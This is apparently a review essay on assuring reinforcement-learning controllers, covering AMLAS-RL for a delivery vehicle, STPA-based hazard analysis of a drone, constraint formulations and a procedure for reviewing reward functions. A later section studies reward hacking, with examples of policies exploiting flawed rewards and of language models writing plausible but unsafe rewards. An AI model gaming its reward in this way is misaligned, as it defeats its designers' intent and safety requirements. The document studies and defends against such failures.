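Whether these results amount to a failure depends on how one reads the requirements. SR1 gives a probability without specifying which missions it covers. If it covers all missions with randomly placed objects, the general tests apply and the policy passes. If it must hold in every situation the operating domain allows, the policy fails, because the vehicle may start at any unoccupied position. Imrie and colleagues take the stricter view, accepting that the general tests and model checking agree with the requirements but concluding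 that the vehicle did not pass stage 5. This seems the better choice for a safety argument, since operators may not be able to keep the vehicle away from its worst starting positions.

They advise the team to return to stage 3 and reconsider all three plans. The training plan could include more starts near the obstacle, since uniform placement presumably produces few of them. Adding close starts to the internal tests would let the developers find the weakness themselves. The team could also narrow the operating domain to forbid starts within 0.3 metres of the obstacle. However, the vehicle can also drive into that range during a mission, so this rule might not solve the whole problem.

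A second round would also need a new verification plan. Once the developers know that close starts caused the failure, they can train for those starts, so repeating the same 250 missions would reveal less about difficulties they had not foreseen. Hawkins and colleagues warn that in supervised learning, developers can find a model that handles a known failure but not the wider class it belongs to. For the vehicle, the verification team might keep the close starts to check the repair and add something new, such as a goal directly behind the obstacle.

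The published example ends before any of this happens, and Imrie and colleagues report no retrained policy or second set of results. They show that the procedure can catch a weakness that the developers' tests missed, but not that returning to stage 3 produces a policy that passes.

### Deployment and physical trials

Because the vehicle did not pass verification, stage 6 is only a sketch of what the team would do with a successful policy. Navigation is one part of a delivery, so the operational scenarios would also include the tasks before and after the drive and a check on the condition of the goods. The log of erroneous behaviour would focus on sequences ending in a collision or an unsafe zone. The team would also look for signs of reward hacking, such as the vehicle learning to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

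Hawkins and colleagues split the deployment claim into a claim that the component meets its requirements when engineers first integrate it and a claim that it continues to meet them in operation. The second claim needs evidence that monitoring will detect erroneous behaviour and that the system will respond acceptably. For the vehicle, Imrie and colleagues suggest post-shielding, a safety filter that replaces the policy's action with a predefined safe one. They do not specify that action, and it may be hard to find one that always works, since even stopping can leave the goods in an unsafe zone.

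There is little evidence so far of how AMLAS-RL works on physical systems. Imrie and colleagues plan to train in a simulator such as Gazebo, then repeat the delivery task on a real robot such as the Husky, a wheeled research vehicle. They also mention an earlier safety case for a learned component on a physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar, but it used only three stages of AMLAS, applied after the component already existed.

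The York team's closest thing to a demonstrator is a robotic arm for dismantling contaminated gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a UR16e industrial arm with a two-finger gripper and two 3D cameras. The team reproduced this setup in the Gazebo simulator for training. They applied AMLAS to the policy's training and deployment, and used the project to work out how to adapt the method to reinforcement learning.

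For the arm, unlike the delivery vehicle, the team has to justify its choice of simulator with evidence about how accurate the physics engine is and how closely the simulated workspace matches the real one. The team also 3D-printed imitation fuel pellets and built a makeshift glass wall to create visual problems for the cameras. But Imrie and Stefanakos give no success rates, failure rates or verification results, so readers can tell that the team tried the process on hardware but not how well the resulting policy performed.

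In June 2025 the AMLAS-RL team promised a more comprehensive application of AMLAS within months. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York group behind AMLAS, had listed no such application on its blog by early July 2026, although the team may have published one elsewhere. The centre's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, where engineers can download the original guidance, links to safety cases for wildfire detection, emergency braking and sepsis treatment but does not mention AMLAS-RL.

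## Finding the hazards and writing requirements for whole trajectories

AMLAS-RL starts with safety requirements already derived from a list of hazards. If the team misses a hazard, no requirement covers it and the team is unlikely to test for it later. Many traditional methods find hazards by dividing a system into parts and working out how each part could fail. This works poorly for a neural-network policy because individual weights have no separate function, and the policy can steer a vehicle into an obstacle even when no part of it has failed.

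### Starting from commands instead of components

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands a controller gives. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs were supposed to detect the landing, but unfolding the legs produced false signals. The software treated these as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected, but the software requirements did not mention them.

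Analysts first identify losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury or a failed mission, and the hazards that would lead to them in worst-case surroundings. They then draw a diagram of what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They use the diagram to look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A controller can go wrong by giving a command when it shouldn't, not giving one when it should, getting the timing or order wrong, or continuing for too long or stopping too soon. Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe control action might occur.

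For the delivery vehicle, one unsafe control action might be "the policy commands full forward speed when the obstacle is straight ahead and too close to steer around". The same command is harmless on open ground, so the description must include the context. The context can also include the past, as in "the policy drives into an unsafe zone when the vehicle has already spent 18 time steps in one". Analysts can write both descriptions without knowing the network's weights.

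Leveson, who created STPA, writes in the handbook that in many comparisons it found everything that HAZOP and other traditional methods found, and more. Comparisons by people with no stake in STPA would be more convincing.

Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe an analysis done before reinforcement-learning policies flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed military aircraft, in July 2023. They assumed that the policy "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the surrounding safeguards would be enough. The aircraft's command limiters kept each command within a fixed range but allowed unsafe combinations. They also kept no record of earlier commands, so they would not have stopped growing oscillations.

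Other problems involved people. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the policy was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the policy was flying. The paper's abstract, in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, calls the possible confusion over who was in control potentially catastrophic. It adds that a scripted manoeuvre for handing control safely back to the pilot introduced its own risks. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team had to deal with some of these problems through test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

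Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, applied STPA to a planned test in which a learned autopilot would join a piloted aircraft in formation. They point out that a wingman exactly at the minimum safe distance still satisfies the distance limit but can be closing too fast to avoid a collision. A list of hazards should therefore include states from which a violation of the limit is unavoidable, as well as the violation itself.

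Assuming a policy could do anything is a good way to check safeguards, but it doesn't show which dangerous commands a particular policy tends to give, or when.

### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers on adapting STPA to learned components. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning by replacing much of the analysis on paper with experiments on a trained policy. Its example is a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, delivering a package in a forest. The drone must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target.

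The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. The team lists three hazards:

- H-1: The drone violates the minimum separation from obstacles.
- H-2: The drone fails to reach its destination.
- H-3: The drone fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

Leveson and Thomas invert each hazard to get a constraint, so "the aircraft comes too close" becomes "the aircraft must keep its distance". Senczyszyn and colleagues give two separation constraints. The drone must keep at least 0.25 metres away, and if it gets closer, something must detect this and act to prevent a collision. An assessor would probably want constraints for H-2 and H-3 too, which have none.

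The next step in ordinary STPA is to draw the control structure. A conventional drone might have separate modules for planning a route and for avoiding obstacles, but here a single network does both. RL-STPA therefore divides the mission instead of the controller. Analysts can divide it into phases in time, group states in which the policy shows similar activation patterns, or rely on expert judgement. For the drone, the analysts used the phases of successful missions to identify three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

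The 20 million time steps of training still cover the whole mission, so the policy can learn behaviour that spans several phases. The team then tests each subtask separately. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts a fixed distance from a tree and must reach a point the same distance beyond it.

Testing the phases separately makes the work manageable, but an isolated test may never include the combination of speed and heading that the drone has when it reaches the tree after the navigation phase of a full mission. Using only successful missions to find the phases could also leave out behaviour that occurs mainly in failures, such as recovering from a near miss. Running full missions with the same disturbances would help to cover both cases.

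For obstacle avoidance, the team identified four unsafe control actions: the policy does not avoid an obstacle, avoids one that isn't there, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. "Avoid obstacle" is an analyst's label for a stretch of the trajectory, since the policy never issues such a command. The team also put "too weakly" in the category that STPA reserves for actions that stop too soon or last too long, whereas Leveson and Thomas treat insufficient braking separately from braking that stops early. As a result, the drone's table has no entry for turning back towards the destination before the drone has cleared the tree.

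### Wind tests, operating limits and retraining

RL-STPA systematically disturbs the simulation to find out when the unsafe actions occur. The suggested disturbances include sensor noise, a field of view up to half blocked, readings up to five frames late, slow motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind up to 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second). The drone study reports results for wind and a different arrangement of trees, with 20 runs in each condition.

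| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| One tree, still air | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees, still air | 90% |

With so few runs, one failure changes the rate by five percentage points, so the difference between 100% and 95% means little. The fall to 55% is much too large to dismiss in this way. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 metres per second mainly to avoidance that was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

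The team concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles of constant size. But even in still air, where every run counted as a success, the drone came closer to the tree than 0.25 metres, which the team defines as hazard H-1. STPA is a worst-case method, so a hazard counts even when it causes no damage. The success rate supports a claim that the drone usually gets past the tree, but the policy violated the separation constraint even in the easiest conditions.

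The wind limit also needs more support. One run in 20 failed at the limit itself, and the team tested nothing between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, so the point at which performance drops sharply is unknown. An operator would also need a reliable way to measure wind speed among the trees and keep the drone grounded when the wind is too strong.

The final step is to change the training. The team added 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. RL-STPA then returns to the subtasks and repeats the tests. The 2026 paper omits the results of this second round. However, September 2025 slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, report that success rose from 55% to 95% after wind was added to training.

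This is a large improvement, but the slides and the paper differ. The slides attribute the 55% to "heavy wind", while the paper attributes it to medium wind. The slides also state that the drone maintained its minimum separation in still air, which the paper contradicts. The slides don't give the number of runs behind the 95% or any separation results for the retrained policy. If the team retrained at the same wind levels it tested, as the paper describes, the improvement may not extend to gusts or other kinds of disturbance.

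Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge several limits of RL-STPA. People still have to choose the subtasks, and the tests find correlations between conditions and failures without explaining what happens inside the network. The method can miss rare failures, a thorough search needs a lot of computing, and all the results depend on the simulator being accurate. An assurance argument can use RL-STPA as evidence that the team searched systematically for hazards, but not as evidence that the team found them all.

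### Averages, probabilities and strict limits

The drone must obey the separation rule throughout a flight, but its success rate depends only on how the flight ends. A requirement on a trajectory has to specify what to measure over the run and how often the result may exceed the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write such a requirement, some of which apply to each time step and others to the whole run.

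For the delivery vehicle, let $C$ be the number of time steps that it spends in unsafe zones during one mission. Suppose that 90% of missions spend 10 steps there and the other 10% spend 110. The average is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 110 = 20$$

so the policy meets an average limit of 20, although one mission in ten exceeds 20 steps by a wide margin. The table compares three forms of the limit, with an illustrative 5% allowance for the second.

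| Form | In symbols | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $E[C] \leq 20$ | Passes, at exactly 20 |
| Probability | $P(C > 20) \leq 0.05$ | Fails, because 10% of missions exceed 20 |
| Strict limit | $P(C \leq 20) = 1$ | Fails, because some missions exceed 20 |

The best choice depends on how the harm occurs. If every step in a zone did the same small amount of damage, an average would be a fair measure of the total damage over thousands of deliveries. If the goods are safe up to some level of exposure and at serious risk beyond it, the number of missions that exceed that level matters more. The vehicle's HAZOP gives a threshold of around 20 steps, which suggests the second case.

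This is why the averages that Imrie and colleagues report are weak evidence about whether the vehicle meets SR2, its exposure limit. The 500 general verification missions spent a total of 7,755 steps in unsafe zones, and a mission breaks the limit at 21 steps, so anywhere from none to 369 of them could have broken it. The average for the 250 missions that started near the obstacle was 23.48 steps, which fails the requirement, but anywhere from four to all 250 of those missions could have broken the limit.

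A low enough average does guarantee a low probability. By Markov's inequality,

$$P(C \geq 21) \leq \frac{E[C]}{21}$$

so an average of 1.05 steps or less would ensure that no more than 5% of missions exceed 20. This is a very demanding target, and it could force the vehicle into long detours when a short crossing would be harmless. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same general point, that a suitable limit on average cost can imply a limit on probability but the two are not equivalent. Their method can train a policy on the probability directly. They give each run a score that depends on whether it stayed safe throughout, and the average of those scores gives the probability.

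Collisions don't have this problem because a mission ends at the first one. The average number of collisions per mission therefore equals the probability of a collision, so the 5.4% rate is the right kind of evidence for SR3, the limit on collisions.

Discounting can make an exposure limit meaningless. Constrained learning often discounts later costs in the same way as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a vehicle that spent all 250 steps of its mission in unsafe zones would have a discounted total just below 20 steps, so no policy could exceed a limit of 20 steps or more. A limit on total exposure has to count every step equally.

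The word "probability" can also refer to different things. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a guarantee that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, average cost stays under the limit. A single run can still exceed the limit, so the guarantee does not mean that nearly every mission would be safe.

### Strict limits and a policy's memory

A strict limit on total exposure is difficult for a policy that cannot tell how much of its allowance it has used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. At each step, a controller can either collect a reward and suffer one unit of damage, or end the run. If the limit is five units, the best plan is to collect five rewards and then stop. But the state looks the same at every step, so a policy that sees only the current state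 cannot tell how many rewards it has collected. It can be sure of staying within the limit only by stopping immediately.

The delivery vehicle's policy has the same weakness. Its 48 range readings do not include the time it has already spent in unsafe zones, so it cannot become more careful as it approaches the 20-step limit. Castellano and colleagues give the controller its remaining budget as an extra input. For the vehicle, this would be a 49th number that starts at 20 and falls by one with each step in an unsafe zone. The developers would have to retrain the policy to use it, and some layouts might still make the limit impossible to meet. Testing alone could not show that the policy meets the limit on every mission, because the next mission might be the first to exceed it.

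The verification team's simplified model has a similar gap. It tracks the vehicle's remaining energy and its distances from objects, but not its accumulated exposure, and the formula for SR2 gives only the expected time in unsafe zones. Adding a counter that runs from 0 to "21 or more" would let the model-checking software calculate the probability of breaking the limit, but the model would have up to 22 times as many states.

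Someone also needs to check the formulas against the original wording. In the version Imrie and colleagues published, code 2 means a collision and code 3 means reaching the goal, but the formulas for SR1 and SR3 swap the codes. Read literally, they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision and no more than 10% to reach the goal. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text, but in a real project the software would check the formulas as written.

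The wording of SR2 also needs some changes. The HAZOP referred to cumulative time, but SR2's limit of 20 steps in an unsafe zone could be read as applying to each visit. SR2 also permits exactly 20 steps, at which substantial risk could already begin according to the HAZOP. A clearer version might be: "The probability that the vehicle spends more than 15 time steps in total in unsafe zones during a mission is at most 0.05, both for random starting positions and for starts within 0.3 metres of the obstacle."

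The 15 and the 0.05 are illustrations, and the team would have to justify both from how exposure affects the goods. A probability limit also treats a mission with 16 steps of exposure the same as one with 200, so the team might add a second limit, with a much lower probability, for very long exposures. Checking the existing policy against the new version may not require more simulation. The team must already have recorded each mission's exposure to calculate the averages, and could count how many missions exceeded 15 steps.

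## Checking the reward function as a source of hazards

A clearly worded requirement has no effect on what a policy learns unless the reward function reflects it. If the function omits the requirement or penalizes violations too lightly, training can succeed completely and still produce a dangerous policy.

A bad reward and poor training can produce the same behavior. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) demonstrates both in a toy world with pits that a program should avoid. With a mistaken reward of +5 for entering a pit, avoiding the pits was still the best plan, but an under-trained program headed for one anyway. With a reward of +20, entering the nearest pit became the best plan, and the program learned to do so in all ten training runs. More training should fix the +5 case, but in the +20 case it would only make the program seek the pit more reliably, so someone has to examine the reward itself.

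### What the delivery vehicle's reward pays for

Imrie and colleagues give the vehicle's reward at each time step as

$$R_t = r_t - c_t, \qquad r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and $c_t$ is the cost of being in an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle. They call $\beta$ a discount factor, but it acts as a weight on progress, and they give no value for it.

The paper lists the penalties as −0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. The formula subtracts them, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points, and spending a whole 500-step practice run in an unsafe zone would earn 50. This is probably an error in the paper, and the code may differ, because a policy trained on the printed formula would be unlikely to have a collision rate as low as 5.4%. An assessor should still run a collision through the code and check that the score goes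 down.

Even with the intended signs, the reward leaves something out. Over a whole run, the progress terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T)$$

because every distance in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A direct route and a long detour earn the same total, so using too much energy costs nothing apart from the effect of discounting. Practice runs also allow twice as many steps as the energy supply does. The policy can therefore collect full reward in training for a route that would leave the vehicle stranded in service.

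The reward also includes no bonus for reaching the goal. With $\beta = 1$, a vehicle that runs out of energy 0.1 metres short of a goal 2 metres away earns 1.9 points out of 2, although its mission has failed. About a third of the verification missions ended with the vehicle out of energy. The reward may have contributed to this, but Imrie and colleagues do not test whether it did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a drone earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously low.

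### Exchange rates between safety and progress

Adding penalties and rewards together sets how much each counts against the others, even if nobody chose those weights. For the vehicle, one collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, five times the exposure the requirements allow on a mission.

The exchange rate between collisions and progress matters more. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the goal is 2 metres away. A policy crashes with probability $p$ before making any progress, and otherwise arrives without entering an unsafe zone. Ignoring discounting, its expected return is

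$$2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p$$

Standing still earns zero, so driving scores higher as long as the crash probability $p$ is below one in six. A policy that crashes on 15% of missions earns 0.2 and beats standing still, although the limit on collisions is 10%. A policy that crashes on 5% earns 1.4, so safer driving scores higher when nothing else changes, but it may not if it loses points elsewhere.

For a journey of $d$ metres, the break-even crash probability is

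$$p^* = \frac{\beta d}{\beta d + 10}$$

It rises to 33% for a journey of 5 metres. For the 2-metre journey, it would be 67% with $\beta = 10$ and 2% with $\beta = 0.1$. A reader needs the value of $\beta$ to tell how much risk the reward allows.

In the published test results for general verification, the controller lost an average of 0.54 points per mission to collisions and 1.55 to unsafe zones. If every mission had covered the full 2 metres with $\beta = 1$, the average return would have been −0.09, slightly worse than never moving. Perhaps $\beta$ was larger, the journeys were longer, discounting changed the balance between rewards and penalties, or training did not find the higher-scoring policy of standing still. It should be possible to tell which from the development log.

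Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made the same kind of comparison for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. Under seven of those nine reward functions, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked. They also calculated the crash rate per kilometre at which driving would score the same as staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, that rate was 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

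These figures describe research from 2021 and earlier, including one paper about a racing game, so they are weak evidence about cars now on the road. The vehicle's reward passes the halfway test on a 2-metre journey, where the crash scores −9. With $\beta = 1$, it would fail on any journey longer than 20 metres, because the progress before the crash would outweigh the penalty.

Some newer work still sets collision penalties low relative to the reward for arriving. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those scores alone, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is below 62.5%. A separate limit on risk could make the trained policy far safer than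 these scores imply, but the safety argument would then depend on the limit instead of the penalties.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and replaces the score for the entire stretch with −5 if there is a collision, so progress earlier in that stretch earns nothing. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) create a mixture of simulated drivers by giving each one a random collision penalty, which the policy receives as an input. With a low setting of 0.1, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 0.2 points, less than the 0.25 awarded for reaching a waypoint. This variation is useful for simulating traffic, but anyone deploying such a policy would have to fix the setting and test the policy at that value.

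Raising the penalty as a remedy can stop a policy from doing anything. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a driving reward with only a collision penalty led to speeds near zero. In *Trajectory First* (2025), much larger collision penalties made one algorithm's robot avoid touching the button it was supposed to press.

Reward functions in industrial control can also encourage faulty behaviour. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a standard test problem whose reward penalises only consumption and wear, which encourages inaction. Penalising only the control error instead encourages the controller to swing between extreme commands.

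Knox and colleagues suggest basing the true collision penalty on the risk people would accept, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it as the policy improves. Training could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. In either case, the true penalty needs to be in place before training ends.

### When guidance changes the best policy

Developers often reward progress toward a destination because a policy rewarded only on arrival may train for a long time before it receives any reward. Adding reward terms to guide learning is called reward shaping. It can speed up training, but it can also change which policy is best.

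In slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away, and the bicycle learned to circle near its starting point. In a simplified version, each step loses 1 point and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, so going forward and back again earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can repeat this forever and earn more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

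Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. Designers assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, they add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the original reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem states that the best policies with this addition are exactly the best policies without it. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted additions sum to

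$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the run has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount. In the bicycle example, a step away from the goal now loses 3 points in addition to the usual 1, and going forward and back loses 2 points overall. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

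While the vehicle is moving, its progress term matches this shaping formula, with no discounting and a potential of $-\beta D$. But the theorem also requires the potential to return to zero when the run ends, including after a crash or when time runs out. If the progress term met that requirement, every run would collect the same total from it, $\beta D_0$, however far the vehicle had driven. Only the penalties would distinguish policies, and standing still would be as good as any other policy.

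The progress term is therefore the only part of the reward that encourages the vehicle to drive, and the theorem does not cover it. A clearer design would give a fixed reward for arriving with energy left and add progress separately, in the form that Ng and colleagues proved does not change the best policy. If the best policy under the original reward crashes too often, the best policy under the shaped reward will too.

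Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. None of the eight they studied in detail separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it changed the best policy. One reward penalised lane changes, for example, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another questionable term, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car could receive for the whole run.

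### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising one reward could lower another. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s expected return under the reward used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under a reward that captures what the designers really want. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

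$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the training score but makes the outcome worse.

Such a pair is easy to construct for the vehicle, again with $\beta = 1$ and a 2-metre journey. Suppose one policy crashes on 9% of missions and spends 15 steps in unsafe zones on every mission. It arrives whenever it does not crash, so it meets all three safety requirements, but its expected return is −0.58. A second policy never enters an unsafe zone and has an expected return of 0.56, but it crashes on 12% of missions, which exceeds the collision limit. Training therefore favours the second policy, which is the wrong one if the designers value meeting the requirements most.

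Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, meaning that one policy can score higher than another on it while scoring lower on the intended reward. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that may choose actions at random. When all such policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Unhackable pairs that meet neither condition always exist if the policies are restricted to a finite set.

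Under this deliberately strict definition, a reward is hackable if a bad exchange is possible, even if training never produces one. A reward's hackability is therefore weak evidence against any particular policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend training policies with such rewards in a controlled setting and validating them before deployment.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues. The training reward must correlate with the true objective under some reference policy, and hacking occurs when the best policy for the training reward does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. This definition is easier to turn into a test. If a learned policy will replace a hand-written controller, engineers can compare the two on collisions and other measures that matter.

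Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained policies on the flawed rewards and scored them on the intended ones. With five of the nine, more capable policies did worse on the intended reward. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability.

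One traffic task was meant to reward short journey times, but the training reward used average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down.

Replacing the intended measure with a different one caused trouble in three of four cases, while getting only the weights wrong did so in one of four. That is too few cases to rank the two errors, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves. The abrupt changes matter more for assurance, because they mean that good results from a small network may not carry over to a larger one trained on the same reward. Longer training and finer control over actions also lowered the true score in some experiments, so an upgrade that seems purely beneficial can require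 new safety tests.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that do this for robots. One of them, Eureka, writes reward code, trains policies with it and revises the code based on the results. Such trials can be run in a simulator, but Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to the physical robot. An assurance argument for a real robot would need that measurement.

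All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the policy looked satisfactory. A reward function tuned this way may suit the tests used for tuning but work badly elsewhere. A language model designing the reward can go through many more revisions than a person, so it becomes more important to keep the final verification scenarios hidden from the tuning process.

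*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that language models can write rewards that sound plausible but are unsafe. It suggests checking these rewards with a second model or a formal verifier, restricting them to safe templates, testing them in simulation and requiring human approval for changes in safety-critical systems. An automated judge is a weak basis for approval on its own. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when judging whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5. Reviewers can inspect a reward written as code and calculate the exchange rates between its terms, whoever wrote it.

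### From a hazard to a design change

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) shows how a hazard can lead to a design change, though it examined a dosing adviser, not a physical controller. The adviser recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and a doctor makes the final decision. Its reward was based mainly on whether the patient survived for 90 days, with smaller terms for organ function and blood lactate.

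A team of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant identified sudden changes in vasopressor dose as a hazard. In records from 2,160 test patients, clinicians made a very large change between consecutive doses for 3% of patients, while the learned policy recommended one for 35%. The policy's recommendations may have been sensible for survival given its data, but the reward did not directly penalize sudden changes in dose.

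Jia and colleagues gave the policy an extra input describing the change from the previous dose and added a penalty for large jumps in dose. They put the penalty in the loss function, the formula that training uses to adjust the network, and left the reward unchanged. The share of patients with a large jump fell to 8%.

They conclude that this meets their requirement to be "close to clinician practice", although 8% is more than twice the clinicians' rate. Because they made both changes together, the results do not show how much each one helped. The comparison also uses patient records, in which the patients' conditions reflect the doses that clinicians gave. Even so, the study links a named hazard to a design change and a measured result, which Imrie and colleagues do not do for the vehicle's reward.

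McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the same dosing hazard to possible failures in the hazard analysis, the training and the software, so a reward review needs to cover all three. The energy term missing from the vehicle's reward is a design fault, while a reversed sign in the code would be a software fault that hazard analysis would not correct.

### A procedure for reviewing a reward

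*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, apart from the eight manual checks by Knox and colleagues. It notes that some of these checks, such as whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, are hard to do by hand. A reviewer can still find many faults by taking four simpler steps, three of them before training begins.

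Start by tracing each safety requirement to a term in the reward. For the vehicle, this gives:

| Requirement | Term in the reward | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive with energy left on at least 60% of missions | Progress towards the goal | Any term for energy or for arriving |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 0.1 points per step | Any extra cost for passing the limit |
| Hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions | 10 points per collision | A reason for choosing 10, and the value of $\beta$ |

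A missing term may be acceptable if another safeguard covers the requirement, in which case the reviewer should record that safeguard. Hazards that fall short of an accident are also worth tracing. For instance, the vehicle receives no penalty for passing just outside the collision distance, whereas *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a penalty that depends on how close other road users are and how they are moving.

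The next step is to calculate the exchange rates and ask the people responsible for the risk whether they accept them. If the operator would not accept one collision to avoid 101 steps in unsafe zones, the weights need to change. A reward of 2 points for arrival and a penalty of 18 for a collision would put the break-even crash rate at 10% for journeys of any length. The reward function would then not favour a policy with a higher crash rate over standing still, but it would not force the policy to stay under 10%. A separate cost signal with its own limit can address that more directly.

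The next step is to write down some sample runs, have people rank them without seeing their returns, and compare that ranking with the ranking by return. The returns below again assume $\beta = 1$, a 2-metre journey and no discounting.

| Run | Return | Acceptable delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 90 steps, none in a zone | 2.0 | Yes |
| Arrives after 240 steps, none in a zone | 2.0 | Yes, but with little energy left |
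| Runs out of energy 0.1 m from the goal, no steps in a zone | 1.9 | No |
| Arrives with 15 steps in zones | 0.5 | Yes |
| Never moves | 0.0 | No |
| Arrives with 21 steps in zones | −0.1 | No |
| Crashes halfway | −9.0 | No |

The third run fails but scores nearly four times as much as the fourth, which is an acceptable delivery. A few minutes of arithmetic can reveal this without training the controller. Running the same examples through the reward code would also catch a reversed sign.

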